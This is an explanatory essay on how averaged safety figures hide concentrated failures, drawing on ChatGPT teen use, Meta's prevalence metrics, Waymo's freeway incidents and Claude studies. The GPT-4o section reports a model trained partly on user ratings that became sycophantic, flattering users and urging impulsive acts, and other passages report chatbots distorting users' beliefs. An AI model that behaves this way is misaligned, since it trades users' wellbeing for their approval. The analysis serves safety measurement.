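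The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, shows how heavily one person can use a chatbot. According to The Daily Aus, court documents show that he and ChatGPT mentioned suicide almost 1,300 times in their conversations. He spent almost four hours a day on the service in the period before his death. His parents allege that ChatGPT pushed him deeper into harmful behaviour. If a metric measured the weekly share of users who sent worrying messages, he would count once, the same as someone who sent a single one. Measuring the share of messages instead would include many of his, but among those of hundreds of millions of other people.

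According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026, found that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. Less than 2% of them use it for more than three hours without a break. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours every day, they would add 3.6 minutes to the average, or about a quarter of all the time teenagers spend on it.

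The same report measures responses to break reminders by conversation. In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or stopped within five minutes. That could mean that most teenagers respond to about half of their reminders, or that half of them always respond and the other half never do. In the second case, the teenagers who never respond may be the ones the reminders are meant to help.

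On the day OpenAI published its report, the non-profit Common Sense Media published a test of the teen version of ChatGPT. Its testers used more than a dozen accounts to hold conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Alerts to parents often arrived late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls took full effect, which can take hours. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none produced a timely alert. Testing so few accounts can't show how often alerts fail across all families, but it can reveal a failure that an average over millions of teenagers would not, provided the testers set up the accounts as a real family would.

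### Repeated exposure

A low rate per message can still add up to a substantial risk for a person who sends many messages. Let p be the chance that any one answer is bad and n the number of answers a person receives. The chance that a given answer is fine is 1 − p. If the answers are independent, the chance that all of them are fine is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

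With p = 0.01% and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5%. Someone who gets 20 answers a day reaches 1,000 in 50 days. After 10,000 answers, the chance is 63%. To keep it to 1% over 1,000 answers, a company would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000, a tenth of the rate in the example.

Independence means that one bad answer does not change the chance of another. In practice, a user who gets one bad answer is more likely to get another, because some people ask much riskier questions than others. Suppose 1% of users get bad answers 1% of the time and everyone else gets none. If all users receive the same number of answers, the overall rate is still 0.01%. After 1,000 answers each, about 1% of users have had a bad answer, instead of the 9.5% expected under independence, but each affected user has had about ten.

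Answers within one conversation also depend on each other, because a chatbot normally takes earlier turns into account, so a mistake can carry forward. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by the company Mpathic, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but had trouble when the risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation. OpenAI tests long conversations separately for a similar reason, and estimated in 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

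The share of users affected has limits that don't depend on exactly how the failures bunch together. If every user receives 1,000 answers and 0.01% of all answers are bad, there is one bad answer for every ten users. At most 10% of users can be affected, which happens if nobody gets more than one bad answer. If every affected user gets only bad answers, the share falls to 0.01%. The 9.5% from the formula is close to the upper limit, so when failures bunch together, the formula overstates how many users are affected and understates how many bad answers each of them gets.

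The 9.5% estimate can be too high or too low for a particular person. Someone who asks only for recipes has almost no risk of getting a dangerous answer about suicide, however many answers they get. But the risk may be far above 9.5% for a person who returns every night to the same long conversation about wanting to die, because the average p comes mostly from other people's harmless requests.

### Views and people at Meta

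Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has spent several years in court over safety claims, and part of the dispute is about which denominator to use. The company regularly publishes the prevalence of content that breaks its rules, meaning that content's share of all content views. Reviewers label samples of content to estimate this share. Meta has also asked users what they have seen, and their answers look much worse.

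Social Media Today describes a complaint in which 33 US states alleged that Meta misrepresented its performance by publishing low rates of hate speech and leaving out the results of an internal survey. Meta had said that hate speech appeared in only 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views. In the internal Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination.

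The Instagram survey figure is more than 180 times the prevalence figure, yet both can be correct. With p = 0.105%, the repeated-exposure formula gives 19.3% after about 200 views, which a regular user could reach in a day or two, and more than 99% after 5,000 views. The survey figure is therefore surprisingly low if people were thinking of a period in which they had viewed thousands of items. This may be because hate speech is concentrated in some people's feeds, or because people overlook or forget much of what they see.

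The two measures also define the problem differently. BEEF, another Meta survey, asks whether people have ever seen anyone on Instagram discriminating against others because of their gender, religion, race or another part of their identity (document from court filings, reproduced in Molly Rose Foundation, 2024). A user can truthfully answer yes about a post that Meta's rules allow.

Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026) reports that nearly one in five Instagram users aged 13 to 15 told Meta they had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see. The survey dates from 2021, as a Meta spokesman points out in Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition in March 2025 that Meta does not generally share survey results and that surveys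 based on self-reports are "notoriously problematic". Awesome Capital's *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* (2026) reports that he also said most of the explicit images came through private messages, where Meta has to consider users' privacy. If Meta's prevalence samples exclude private messages, those images can't raise the published prevalence figure.

Mosseri has a point about surveys, since people misremember and those with bad experiences may be more likely to answer. When Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader, presented the BEEF results at a trial in New Mexico, Meta's lawyers challenged the survey's credibility, according to Particle.news' *Meta Presses Key Witness Over Teen Harm Research*. But prevalence also depends on human judgement. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram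 rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. An outside assessment in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) found the company's enforcement figures fairly stated according to Meta's own criteria. This gives some assurance that Meta calculated the figures properly, but not that views are the right thing to count.

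The courts haven't settled that either. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. Fortune (2026) reports that the case concerned what Meta hid about child sexual exploitation and children's mental health, and mentions no finding about prevalence. Meta said it would appeal. The penalty depended on a count of people. According to Quartz, the state wanted roughly $2 billion, based on 208,000 teenage users a month. The jury decided on 37,500 violations, which one juror described as an estimate of how many teenagers in the state may have been affected, and the penalty was $375 million.

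In the states' federal case, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in June 2026 to dismiss the deception claims before trial. Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), makes no finding about any specific statement because neither side had identified the statements at issue. The statements it discusses under deception are about whether the platforms are addictive. Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Loses Bid to Dismiss States' Claims That Facebook, Instagram Addict Children* (2026).

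The trial began on August 18 and ended in a settlement eight days later. Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026) but admitted no wrongdoing (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). The judge approved the deal the same day and suspended the trial (Daily Journal), so the case produced no verdict on whether Meta's published rates had misled anyone.

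The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's raw data as well as its aggregated data, according to Tech Policy Press. With the raw data, the auditor could in principle count affected people as well as views. The settlement also sets a new aggregate target that requires Meta to respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content. Meta could meet this target even if it responded late to every report about one uncommon kind of harm.

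## Averages across tasks and groups

An AI system can score well overall but fail almost every time at one kind of request. It can also fail people who have something in common, such as a dialect or a disease. To find these failures, someone has to know which cases belong together, and often nobody has recorded that.

### Groups without labels

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) coined the term "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, a study of medical images, where the labels often leave out important subgroups. Their most worrying example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random scan with the condition above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.87 overall, matching earlier published results.

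A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors commonly use to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The model scored 0.94 on those and 0.77 on the rest, apparently because it had learned to recognise the tube as well as the illness. A patient with a drain is already being treated and is usually in little danger, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. So the model was weakest on the patients who most needed it, but its overall score mostly reflected its performance on the others.

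Reading the errors only works if the reader spots the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried labelling subgroups in advance, and found that a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones. But experts can label only the groups they think of, so the researchers also had software group the scans by how the model represented them internally. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the scans in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The same method found no useful split in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

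*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that medical researchers usually break results down by recorded attributes, and that this method cannot expose failures caused by image features missing from clinical records.

Software can usually detect which language a user is writing in, but breaking results down by language may still hide failures. Badhe and colleagues review research in which models were more likely to produce unsafe content and to stray from instructions in languages with little training text. They also describe weaker performance on African American Vernacular English, and on Indian languages typed in Latin letters, even when the model seemed to understand what the user meant. A breakdown by language might count African American Vernacular English as English and Hindi typed in Latin letters as Hindi, which would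 hide the weaker performance on both. These results come from tests, so they don't measure how often the failures occur in everyday use.

Searching many groups for weak ones can also turn up groups that look weak only by chance, especially small ones. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that such searches can produce unstable groups and exaggerated effects. Anyone who finds a weak group in one batch of data should check the result on another.

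### Micro, macro and worst-group averages

Once the groups have labels, there are several ways to combine their scores. Let group g have n_g cases, of which the model gets a share a_g right, and let there be k groups. Then

micro average = Σ n_g a_g / Σ n_g

macro average = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_k) / k

worst-group score = the smallest a_g

The micro average is the ordinary overall score. It counts every case equally, so, like the overall failure rate, it gives larger groups more weight. The macro average counts every group equally, whatever its size. The worst-group score counts only the group with the worst result.

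*BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) asked six language models whether it was safe to do various things with development boards, the small circuit boards that people use to build and test electronic devices. A typical question is whether a board can take a 9-volt supply. The models could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient info", and the correct answers came from manufacturers' documents. The 298 scenarios fall into six families. In 41 scenarios, a fact that the answer depends on is missing, so the correct answer is "insufficient info".

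The best model, Gemma-3-12B, got 69.1% of scenarios right when it had the board's rules and had to set out its reasoning in four steps, but only 19.5% (8 of 41) of those with missing information. The other five models got between 0% and 14.6% of these right. Of the 27 scenarios that all six models got wrong, 26 had missing information. The models almost always gave a definite verdict, even when they had no basis for one.

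The macro figures below are averages of the published scores for the six families. The last row is for a hypothetical model that answers "unsafe" to everything.

| Model | Micro average | Macro average | Worst family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.1% | 65.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.3% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Always "unsafe" | 48.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

The hypothetical model gets nearly half the scenarios right regardless of their content, because the largest family consists entirely of unsafe operations. Llama-3.2-3B's micro average is barely higher. The macro average reduces this advantage, but Gemma-3-12B's macro average is only about three points below its micro average. Its five decent scores outweigh one very low one, so only the worst-group score makes the failure obvious.

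The micro average also depends on how often each kind of question comes up. Information is missing from 14% of the scenarios, but beginners who ask a chatbot about their electronics project may well leave out a crucial detail more often. If half of all questions lacked such a detail, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy would fall to about 48% without any change to the model.

Even the score for a single family can overstate how well a model performs. One family consists of pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether a value is just below or just above the limit. Gemma-3-12B got 63% of these scenarios right, but it got both scenarios right in only 4 of the 15 pairs. A model that ignored the value and gave the same verdict for both scenarios in each pair would score 50%.

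Accuracy also gives equal weight to approving an unsafe operation and rejecting a safe one, although the difference matters a great deal to someone about to connect a power supply. With no rules and no reasoning steps, the six models on average approved 66.3% of the unsafe operations and wrongly rejected 35.4% of the safe ones. With both, they approved only 24.7% of the unsafe operations but rejected 48.2% of the safe ones.

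All six models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the strongest current systems would probably do much better. The results still show how far apart the three averages can be on the same answers.

Developers can also train a model to improve on its worst-performing group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes GroupDRO as the standard method. GroupDRO focuses training on whichever group the model currently handles worst, so it requires someone to have labelled the groups. A worst-group score has the same limitation. It covers only the groups on the list, and a different list may give a different worst group. It also ignores the size of the group, so a company that relied on it alone might spend a long time fixing a failure that affects very few people.

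### When the mix of tasks changes

Because the overall rate depends on the mix of tasks, it can rise while the model gets safer at every one of them. Statisticians call this Simpson's reversal, or Simpson's paradox. In the following invented example, a company replaces its chatbot's model, and each model handles a million conversations:

| Task | Old model: bad / total | Old rate | New model: bad / total | New rate |
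|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 180 / 900,000 | 0.02% | 60 / 600,000 | 0.01% |
| Health | 1,000 / 100,000 | 1% | 2,400 / 400,000 | 0.6% |
| All | 1,180 / 1,000,000 | 0.118% | 2,460 / 1,000,000 | 0.246% |

The failure rate halves for coding and falls by 40% for health, yet the overall rate more than doubles. Health questions are much riskier than coding questions, and their share of traffic has grown from 10% to 40%, perhaps because people noticed the new model was better at them.

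To remove the effect of the mix, apply the new rates to the old traffic:

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.6% = 0.069%

With the old mix, the overall rate would have fallen by about 42%, from 0.118% to 0.069%. If the mix stays fixed, the overall rate can't rise when every task's rate falls.

When read from right to left, the table shows the opposite case, in which a company switches to a model that is worse at both tasks while its traffic moves towards coding. The company could truthfully announce that its rate of unsafe conversations had fallen by half.

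The unadjusted rate still matters, though, because more than twice as many conversations went badly with the new model. The adjusted rate is the right one for judging the model, but estimating how much help people might need afterwards requires the raw count of bad conversations. Whether the new model did more harm than good depends on where people would otherwise have asked the extra 300,000 health questions. If they would have used a worse website, they may be better off despite the higher rate.

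### Personal conversations with Claude

Anthropic published real figures of this kind in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation gives someone false beliefs, replaces their moral judgement with the model's, or leads them to act against their own values. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. Another Claude model rated the conversations from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

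The most common severe problem, distortion of a person's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which Anthropic gives as roughly 1 in 1,300. Counting moderate and severe cases of all three kinds of problem, the rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Comparing these topic rates directly with the 0.076% would exaggerate the difference, because they include moderate cases.

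A fairer comparison would use an overall rate that includes moderate cases. The study found 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe distortion of beliefs, 7,883 with distortion of value judgements, and 13,172 with distortion of actions. The overall rate is therefore between 0.9%, if the largest set contains the other two, and 1.9%, if none of the sets overlap. The rate for relationships is about four to nine times the overall rate.

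Software development accounts for about 40% of all conversations, which lowers the average. If more programmers started using Claude, the average would fall further even if nothing changed for people who ask about their marriage.

These rates measure risk, and confirmed harm is rarer. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user regretted an action in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because few people come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than the rest, so a company that tracked average satisfaction would count them as successes.

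Sharma and colleagues also had to consider whether a trend came from a changing mix of cases, the question behind Simpson's reversal. In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, they found that disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. One possible explanation was that people had started to bring Claude more personal problems. The riskiest topics did make up a larger share of conversations, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase.

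That check doesn't prove the models got worse, because the mix can also change within a topic, for example if the people who discuss their relationships are more distressed than those who did so a year earlier. Signs of vulnerability did become more common over the period. The increase came around the time of the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, and the people who rate conversations may have changed too. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause.

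### Waymo's average and its blind spot

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes one of the most detailed safety records of any AI system. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%.

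An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same cities. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

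The 68% reduction is an average over four cities with very different results. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two such crashes there, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo and human drivers spread their miles differently over the four cities, but this barely affected the total. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes. They had 64, which is 67% fewer.

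For injury crashes, the two analyses agree closely on the total but not on the cities:

| City | Reduction according to Waymo | Reduction according to Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 90% | 76% |
| Phoenix | 71% | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 77% |
| All cities studied | 82% | 81% |

San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three cities in Waymo's analysis and the smallest in the other. Part of this difference may be chance, because the right-hand column rests on only 14 Waymo crashes. The two analyses also use different human crash rates. Waymo assumes that human drivers in San Francisco would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for the whole urban area. Waymo's figure is higher because it gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and risky, and because it adds an estimate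 of unreported crashes. The close agreement on the total is therefore partly a coincidence, and neither column is a sound basis for deciding which city has the safest robotaxis.

Waymo also breaks down its results by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and its cars probably didn't cause most of them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often.

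None of these breakdowns would have revealed the problem that led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to bar Waymo from freeways on November 11, 2026. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety. Similar incidents had occurred in May and continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to fix the problem.

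The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

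Waymo's 82% and the DMV's finding can both be true, partly because a few incidents barely change a rate calculated over millions of miles. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where the company says its cars have driven too few miles so far, and it counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. A robotaxi that drives past the cones on a freeway without hitting anything is therefore excluded from the published rate for both reasons.

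A better measure of this failure would divide the number of closures Waymo's cars entered by the number they encountered. Three mistakes in ten encounters would be much more alarming than three in 10,000, but dividing by all the miles Waymo has driven would give a rate that rounds to zero in both cases.

### Is total harm what counts?

A defender of Waymo could reply that none of this matters much, because people on the road want to avoid injury and the cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. A regulator who concentrates on a few odd incidents could end up causing more injuries. Waymo makes a related argument for not waiting for perfect technology. It cites RAND Corporation modelling that compared introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than people with waiting years until they were much safer, and found that the earlier introduction prevented more harm.

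The numbers strongly support this reply. Waymo's injury crash rate is 3.1 per million miles below its human benchmark, and Waymo said in an earlier update that it drove more than 4 million miles a week. If human drivers drove those miles instead, we would expect about 12 more injury crashes a week. Anyone who wants to shut down the whole service because of the construction zones has to justify those additional crashes.

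But the DMV barred the cars only from freeways and let them continue on city streets, where Waymo measured its advantage. The total-harm argument can even support such a restriction. In a hypothetical city, robotaxis would have 70 injury crashes on ordinary streets, where human drivers would have 380, and 20 in construction zones, where human drivers would have 5. Using robotaxis everywhere would reduce the total from 385 crashes to 90, or by 77%. Using them only on ordinary streets and leaving the construction zones to human drivers would reduce it to 75. Even someone who cares only about the total should therefore want to know about the construction zones, because keeping robotaxis out of them would prevent 15 more crashes.

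The actual order was broader, covering all freeway driving. On an open freeway, Waymo's cars may well be safer than human drivers, in which case the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so the 82% figure can't show whether the ban was right.

Counting past harm also works poorly for rare disasters. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that about 22 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes per billion miles off the freeways. That rate implies about six over Waymo's 271 million miles, so one or two fatal crashes in work zones would noticeably change the comparison. Work-zone incursions that hurt nobody are among the few warnings of such crashes.

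A local failure can also destroy the total benefit by damaging public trust. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's driverless programme closed after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that Cruise's closed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. If Waymo's cars do prevent hundreds of injuries, a preventable accident among road workers could close its programme too, and so lead to far more injuries than the accident caused directly.

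A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Fewer crashes at intersections benefit almost everyone in a city, including road workers. But while they work on the road, these workers face an extra risk that most passengers don't, and they have little say in whether the cars are there.

For chatbots, the total-harm argument is harder even to state. Waymo can compare its crashes with those human drivers would have had, because the police have recorded human crashes for decades. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often a friend, an internet forum or a horoscope confirms someone's delusions or persuades them to leave their partner. Sharma and colleagues can estimate how often Claude might do so, but without those records they can't calculate whether Claude users are better or worse off overall.

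## Averages across time, and release tests that missed a fault

An average over a long period can hide a bad week. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and normally endorses a user's harmful idea in 1% of them. A faulty update raises that to 20% for five days, until the company withdraws it. The average over a 90-day quarter is

(5 × 20% + 85 × 1%) / 90 ≈ 2.1%

A steady rate of 2.1% would produce the same figure, but the five faulty days contained a million bad conversations, more than the 850,000 in the other 85 days combined.

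Shorter reporting periods help, but how much depends on when they begin. If all five days fall in one 30-day month, that month averages 4.2%. If two fall in one month and three in the next, the monthly averages are 2.3% and 2.9%. Google's worst-window method for uptime would find the five days wherever they fell, as long as someone had counted the bad conversations each day.

A fault that is both brief and narrow almost disappears. Let Δ be the rise in the failure rate inside the affected slice, w the slice's share of traffic, t the length of the fault and T the length of the reporting period. The overall rate then rises by

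Δ × w × t/T

If the update in the example had reached only 10% of conversations, the quarterly average would have risen by about 0.1 percentage points (19 × 0.1 × 5/90), from 1% to 1.1%.

A monthly average can also hide an ordinary outage. On June 16, 2026, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes, and about 10% of requests to Opus 4.8 failed for another 80 minutes, according to the company's status-page notice *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). If traffic was even and nothing else went wrong that month, 99.97% of June's requests to Opus 4.8 succeeded.

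Comparing the periods before and after a change has a different weakness, because other things may change at the same time. Suppose 5% of sessions with a coding tool normally go badly, and a fault raises this to 8%. In the same week, the company fixes the fault and ships an update that adds two percentage points to the rate. The rate falls from 8% to 7%, so the harmful update looks like an improvement.

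An A/B test avoids this problem by randomly assigning users to the old or the new version over the same days, so anything else that changes should affect both groups alike. But the test compares only what the company measures. In April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test whose results favoured an update that the company had to withdraw within days.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

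OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The company wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

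The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

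OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users do harm. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress over time.

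The small number of users who tried the new model in the A/B test also seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The software developer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first statement thin but welcomed the second. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, Willison (2025) compares the second statement to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. He thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers' judgment.

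Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned OpenAI. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the New York Times, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone called the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In that account, the version won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and management approved it to prioritise engagement. In both accounts, OpenAI gave favourable usage data more weight than the judgement of people who had talked to the model at length.

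The behaviour may also have started before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. The emails can't show how common such conversations were, but if the older model was already too agreeable, comparing the update with it would have understated the problem.

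OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release. It said it would block a release based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

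### What A/B tests and staged rollouts can catch

OpenAI judged its A/B tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all combined across users. These metrics measure whether people like a model, so they work as a safety check only if people dislike what harms them. Sycophancy is close to the worst case for that assumption, because people tend to like it even when it harms them. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied at Anthropic had the same weakness.

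The test was also not independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to help decide whether the result was good. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both the training and the test.

A larger test would not have solved this, because more users would have supplied more approval. A longer test might have helped if people grew tired of the flattery. Someone may enjoy constant agreement for two days but regret two months later what it led them to do. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

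In a staged rollout, a company releases an update to a small share of users, then to more users in steps. This limits how many people a fault can reach before someone stops it. It also gives rare faults time to show up, though they may still not be visible in the overall figure.

Suppose a coding tool has a million sessions a day. The company gives an update to 1% of them and keeps another 1% for comparison, so each group has 10,000 sessions a day. About 5% of sessions normally go badly, or 500 in each group. The update ruins half of the sessions that people resume after a long break. Such sessions are only 0.5% of the total, so the test group has about 50 of them, and about 25 go badly instead of two or three. This raises the group's total by about 22, which nobody would notice from the totals because chance alone typically makes the two groups differ by about 31.

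After ten days, the gap would be about 225, compared with a typical chance difference of 97. That is large enough to raise suspicion, which is the reason for a "soak period" of limited use before a wider release. Counting resumed sessions separately would reveal the fault on the first day. But both methods require a record of which sessions went badly, and in GPT-4o's case the records showed that users were pleased.

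### Claude Code, March and April 2026

A year later, Anthropic had a quality problem with Claude Code, its agent for writing software. People got worse code, lost time and ran into usage limits sooner. This wasn't a safety failure, but a safety failure could escape notice in the same way.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API that other companies' software uses to reach the models.

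| Change | Dates | Where it applied | What Anthropic's checks showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default setting | Slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle | Nothing, because the tests didn't reproduce it |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sessions with the new system prompt | Nothing, until Anthropic ran more tests |

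Anthropic reduced the reasoning deliberately, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so the company made it the default and told users in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company restored the higher default on April 7.

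The bug came from an attempt to make old sessions faster and cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, but it did so at every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used its tools in odd ways.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's daily use. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

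The instruction to write less limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in final answers unless a task required more detail. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and saw no decline. During the investigation, staff removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the instruction. Anthropic removed it in the April 20 release.

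InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes this as a 3% drop in quality, but the figure comes from one evaluation. If ten evaluations counted equally and the other nine stayed the same, the average would fall by only about 0.3%. A summary score could therefore have hidden the drop even from a company that had run the right test.

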